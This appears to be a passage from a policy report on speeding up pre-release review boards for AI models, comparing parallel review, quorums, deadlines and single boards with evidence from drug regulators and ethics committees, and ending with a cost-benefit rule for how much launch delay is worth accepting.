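| Arrangement | Average length of review | Chance of delaying the launch | Average delay to the launch |
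|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 20 days | 73% | 7.0 days |
| All at once, five reports needed | 9.1 days | 14% | 0.6 days |
| All at once, any three reports enough | 3.1 days | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

The arrangement also determines how long a slower board delays the launch. If the members of a diverse board each need 5 days instead of 4, perhaps because they have more unfamiliar material to read, the launch is delayed by a further 4.5 days on average in a sequential review and 0.8 days in a parallel one.

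Parallel work helps less if the reviewers are all waiting for the same thing, such as a document from the developer. It also can't shorten a meeting that starts only after the last report arrives. The reviewers must be able to start when the testing does. If they need the finished test results, the whole 9.1 days of review comes after the 14 days of testing.

### Starting before the work is complete

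Giving reviewers early access can keep a review from delaying a release, because the review overlaps with other work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for some cancer drugs through Real-Time Oncology Review, which lets its staff examine trial results before the company submits a complete application. An AI developer could similarly give reviewers an early version of a model. But the developer may change the model afterwards, so someone still has to check the final version for new faults.

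An early start can also make a review look shorter than it was if the early weeks aren't counted. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the FDA's head, Marty Makary, said the agency had approved two drugs in a record 44 and 55 days. The research service Agency IQ objected that Makary had started counting when the FDA accepted the applications for review, typically about two months after a company submits them. The company has to wait through those two months too before it can sell the drug.

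### What a quorum gives up

In the example, a quorum of three shortens the average review by six days but brings the average launch forward by only 0.6 days, because the testing takes 14 days anyway. But the board then always decides without two of its five reports.

One of those two reports may contain something nobody else noticed. If the board has only one biologist, who works as quickly as the other reviewers, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will decide without the biologist's report. If the biologist needs 8 days on average because the biological tests are harder to interpret, the chance rises to 61 per cent. A quorum is more likely to include reviewers who finish quickly, and they may have the least to check.

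A deadline on day 14 would work better here. Like the quorum, it would almost always let the launch go ahead on time. If everyone averaged 4 days, at least one report would be missing only 14 per cent of the time. The board would lack the slower biologist's report 17 per cent of the time instead of 61. The company could also require the biologist's report before any decision, but that works only if it knows in advance whose knowledge will matter.

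Drug regulators face a similar choice when they rely on approvals from other countries. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, describe a British route that allows 60 days for recognising an approval by another trusted regulator. They expect New Zealand's proposed version to save less time because it requires approvals from two regulators. But a second approval gives some protection against one regulator's mistake.

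### Reviewing cancer drugs in several countries at once

Project Orbis is an example of parallel review. Since 2019, drug companies have been able to apply to the FDA and other countries' regulators for approval of a cancer drug at about the same time. FDA's *Project Orbis* lists partners in eight countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The regulators share information, but each makes its own decision, so a disagreement doesn't stop any of them from approving a drug.

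*Project Orbis* (2020) reports that in the project's first year, the median gap between applying to the FDA and applying to a partner agency was 0.6 months. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partner agencies. Those figures don't show how long the same drugs would have taken without the project.

*Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) compares 31 applications made to the Swiss regulator through Orbis with 41 other cancer drug applications from the same period.

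| Swiss regulator | Through Orbis | Outside Orbis |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap after the application to the FDA | 33 days | 168 days |
| Median review time | 235.5 days | 314 days |
| Share approved | 77% | 76% |
| Decisions that matched the FDA's | 81% | 76% |

Earlier applications account for more of the difference than faster reviews do, and in Australia they account for all of it. Skerritt and colleagues report that companies applied in Australia a median of 395 days sooner for Orbis drugs, although the reviews took 23 days longer than for other cancer drugs. An Australian patient could therefore get a drug about a year sooner. Reviews were also 50 days longer in Brazil and 2 days longer in Israel.

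Orbis drugs might have moved faster anyway, because the FDA selects ones that qualify for priority review. Many applications also aren't submitted in parallel. In the most common type, the company typically applies to the partner country only after the FDA has approved the drug. The Swiss figures also don't show whether the decisions were accurate. Similar approval rates suggest that the regulator did not lower its standards, but regulators who share their analysis may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between separate reviews.

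Dividing up a review saves time, but coordination uses up some of it. In the Access Consortium, regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can each assess different parts of an application and check one another's work. Skerritt and colleagues report that this shortened the median review by 102 days in Switzerland and 86 in Singapore, but by only 27 in Australia and 5 in Canada. To make the coordination possible, companies must give long notice before applying and submit nearly identical documents to every country. The regulators judged work-sharing too slow to use during the COVID-19 pandemic.

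The Orbis approach would let the American and British institutes test AI models at the same time instead of one after the other. A company would still have to decide what to do if only one institute objected.

### Replacing many ethics boards with one

Another way to shorten a review is to have fewer reviewers. When several American hospitals took part in the same medical study, each traditionally asked its own ethics board to approve it. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* calls these separate reviews inefficient and duplicative, and says the boards sometimes contradicted one another. Most federally funded studies at several American sites must now use a single board, as *Local context review by single institutional review boards* explains. As of July 2026, the FDA had not extended this rule to the drug trials it regulates. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) described the extension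 that month as a potential rulemaking.

A single board can shorten approval without bringing the study's start forward by as much. In an influenza vaccine trial cited in DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*, approval took 81 days on average with a single board and 121 with local review, a difference of 40 days. The first participant joined only 23 days sooner, after 126 days instead of 149, perhaps because other preparations were not ready. This is weak evidence because only one site kept its own review.

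Central review was slower than local review, however, in a study of brain injuries at 66 European centres. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median of 138 days for central review and 50 for local review. The central figure covers several arrangements. The median was 98 days where the central board's approval was enough for the whole country, and 189 where most centres also needed an extensive local review afterwards. The countries differed in their rules and perhaps in much else, but adding a central board without removing the local ones is an obvious source of delay.

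American institutions have had the same problem. According to *ACTIV trials*, many sites in COVID-19 trials kept their own review requirements even though they had to use a single board. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* describes a trial that started two months late because single-board approval took longer than expected. Some institutions insisted on doing their own detailed review before handing over responsibility. An AI company could make the same mistake if it created a release board but let its legal, security and policy departments each repeat the board's work.

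Removing reviewers can also remove information. The most common concern about single ethics boards is that they may overlook local circumstances, such as the needs of the people a particular hospital serves. Hospitals can send this information to the board, but they first have to recognise that it matters. Project Orbis avoids this loss by keeping reviewers in every country, but this uses more staff time.

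### Combining judgements without a consensus

A group can also save time by not trying to agree. *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that team members in the Good Judgment Project discussed their reasons but submitted anonymous forecasts. Warren Hatch, who runs a forecasting company that grew out of this research, told Aviva Investors that a group with diverse views can analyse itself "into paralysis". Hatch recommends asking a specific question and using the median forecast instead of requiring consensus.

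Hatch describes this process as very fast but gives no timings. Each person estimates a figure, such as investment returns over ten years, and explains it. Participants comment on and vote on the explanations, then revise their estimates once. The process ends after that revision, whereas a discussion that requires consensus continues until everyone agrees.

Hatch thinks it is an advantage that the median ignores outliers, because an eccentric forecast does no harm, and if it proves right, the others can pay more attention to that person next time. A board reviewing a dangerous model may not want to find out only afterward that the outlier was right. It could use the median for most questions but require a discussion whenever one reviewer's estimate is far above the rest. That would bring back some of the delay, but only when someone might know something important.

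Combining votes may also just pass a disagreement on to whoever acts on the result. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes a study of the FDA's advisory committees, whose members vote on whether to recommend a drug. The FDA approved drugs faster when a larger share of the committee had voted for them. Stronger drugs probably win more votes and are easier to approve, so the split votes may not have caused the slower approvals.

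### Fixing criteria and sorting cases in advance

Reviewers can settle some arguments before the results arrive. A board might agree to hold back any model that completes more than 2 of 20 dangerous tasks. If the model completes 3, nobody has to argue about whether 3 is too many. The reviewers may spend just as long arguing about the limit, but they do it while the developer is still building the model.

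The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the trial that started two months late, the University of Pittsburgh, which ran the single review, began sending other institutions forms partly filled in with standard answers, which reduced delays from errors. But agreeing on a form is much easier than agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. Fixed criteria also can't cover unforeseen dangers, and finding those is one of the main reasons to appoint a diverse board. The board would need a way to depart from its criteria when a reviewer finds one.

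Sorting cases by risk saves time because only some go to the full board. Under American rules, one experienced reviewer can approve certain low-risk medical studies through expedited review. Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025) gives a median of 60 days for new studies that went to the full board and 36 for those that were expedited. For changes to existing studies, the figures were 42 and 6 days. Low-risk studies may be simpler, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from avoiding a committee. Expedited reviews of new studies still took 36 days, so much of the wait had nothing to do with getting a full board to agree.

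Sorting may save little time on the most advanced AI models. Britain's 60-day route for recognising foreign approvals excludes first-of-their-kind drugs because they need closer examination. By the same logic, a small update to an AI model could go to two reviewers, but a model with abilities that no earlier model had would still need the full board. Someone also has to do the sorting, and may mistake a dangerous update for a minor one.

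### Reviewers who already know each other

Colleagues who know each other have less to explain, which may have helped the analyst teams of former classmates and the diverse student groups that caught up over a semester. Ethics boards offer some evidence that delays shrink with time. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* describes an American research network in which hospitals had to learn to work with central boards. Between 2018 and 2021, the median time from inviting a hospital to rely on a central board to receiving the hospital's application fell from 147 days to 95.

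That improvement was in the paperwork between institutions. The median time for the boards' own review of the main study plan ranged from 56 to 77.5 days over five years. In *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, the first hospital waited 11 months for approval and later ones waited about a month. Familiarity may have helped, but the board had also already reviewed the study, so it had less left to do.

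A shared language can also matter. Skerritt and colleagues write that the Access Consortium may struggle to add members partly because several other regulators don't work in English. Limited access to translated Japanese reports also makes it harder for other countries to rely on Japan's reviews.

A company could save this time by choosing reviewers with the same training, but they might then be more likely to make the same mistakes. It could also save time, with less of that risk, by keeping the same mixed board from one release to the next and having members agree early on what technical terms mean. Even so, people who work together for years may start to overlook the same things.

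### What deadlines do to drug reviews

In the five-reviewer example, a deadline does harm only if a report is missing. But real reviewers may meet a deadline by checking less. The best evidence on this comes from the FDA, which accepted review deadlines in 1992 in return for being allowed to collect fees from drug companies. The agency had to meet the deadlines for 90 per cent of drugs or risk losing some of those fees.

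*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) linked approvals made shortly before a deadline to more safety problems later. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures but said the FDA's records also had errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. These percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

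Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues revisited the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and found strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. When the deadline for standard drugs was 12 months, approvals were concentrated in the twelfth month. After the FDA adopted a 10-month deadline, they were concentrated in the tenth. Approvals had not bunched this way before the deadlines existed.

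Their evidence on safety is more open to dispute. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the agency may have cut short its final work on warning labels and risk management plans, which could explain the difference. If so, the deadline mainly affected the last steps of the review, which weren't necessarily the least important.

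In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his colleagues Schick and Lanthier argue that the 2012 analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and additional controls, they found that the link it reported was "neither robust nor statistically significant". In another study by FDA officials, reported by RAPS and covering more than 200 drugs, closeness to the deadline did not help predict later warnings or withdrawals.

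Other researchers have found a link between approval near a deadline and more safety problems. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes their study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Of the 123 safety events they counted, 59 were milder safety announcements. The FDA officials counted only severe warnings and withdrawals, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

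Informal deadlines may have similar effects. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approved unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. In the United States, 15 per cent of approvals came in December, compared with about 8 per cent if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reported side effects, including deaths, though drugs also generate more reports when more people take them. The drugs did not appear to be more complicated than others, and companies had not timed their applications to produce a December rush.

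It is fairly clear that deadlines make regulators decide sooner, and plausible but disputed that they make the decisions worse. Parallel review may need more staff and coordination, but each reviewer can still take as long as the work needs. A deadline needs little of either, but it removes the wait by limiting the work reviewers can do. A company can combine the two by starting all its reviewers early and setting the deadline late enough that most will finish comfortably. Cohen and colleagues also suggest re-examining some of the drugs that regulators approve in busy periods before giving final permission. An AI board could likewise re-examine any model it approved on the last day.

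### How much delay is worth accepting?

Some delay will remain even after a company has arranged its review well. Whether to accept it depends on how much harm the extra review prevents and how much each day of waiting costs:

longest delay worth accepting = (expected harm avoided − expected cost of false alarms) / cost of one day's wait

In a made-up case, a broader board has a 1 per cent chance of catching a serious fault that a narrower board would miss. The fault would do $500 million of harm, so the expected harm avoided is $5 million. The broader board also has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly holding back the model for 30 days. If each day costs $1 million, the expected cost of false alarms is 0.02 × 30 × $1 million = $0.6 million. The broader board is worth having if it adds less than 4.4 days to the launch. (The time needed to repair a real fault doesn't count here, on the assumption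 that the company would have to repair it eventually anyway.)

A review can pass this test and still go on too long. Suppose each extra day costs $1 million, and reviewers have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding the same $500 million fault on the first day, 0.25 per cent on the second and 0.125 per cent on the third. Ignoring false alarms, the three days together prevent about $4.4 million of expected harm and cost $3 million. But the third day prevents only about $0.6 million, less than it costs, so the company should stop after two.

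The loss from a day's wait should include users' losses, which may differ greatly from the company's. If customers buy a rival's equally good model, the company loses sales but its customers lose little. If a model would help hospitals or repair security flaws, waiting could do serious harm. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* makes this argument about drugs for terminal illnesses. Regulators normally accept a 2.5 per cent risk that an ineffective drug will pass a trial. For diseases such as pancreatic cancer, the article cites a calculation that weighs this risk against the harm of withholding an effective drug and puts the best threshold between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent.

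The harm avoided depends heavily on whether the company can undo the release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of the weights once people have downloaded them. The $500 million in the example could come from a fault that does $10 million of harm a day for 50 days before the company notices and withdraws the model. The table varies only how long the harm lasts.

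| Release | Total harm from the fault | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Company withdraws the model after 10 days | $100 million | 0.4 days |
| Company withdraws the model after 50 days | $500 million | 4.4 days |
| Nobody can withdraw the model, and the harm lasts 500 days | $5 billion | 49.4 days |

If the company can quickly reverse a release, better monitoring after launch may be worth more than another week of review. If it can't, even several more weeks of review may be worthwhile, and leaving the slowest specialist out of the quorum would be a poor way to save a few days.

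However, withdrawing a model doesn't always undo the harm. If someone uses it to steal medical records or make a biological weapon on the day it's released, switching it off the next day is too late to prevent the harm. A company should therefore treat a release as irreversible if the worst harm could happen before anyone notices the fault, even if the model runs only on the company's own servers. It can reduce that risk by giving the model to a few customers first while the review continues, but only if those customers are unlikely to misuse it and the company can keep it from everyone else.
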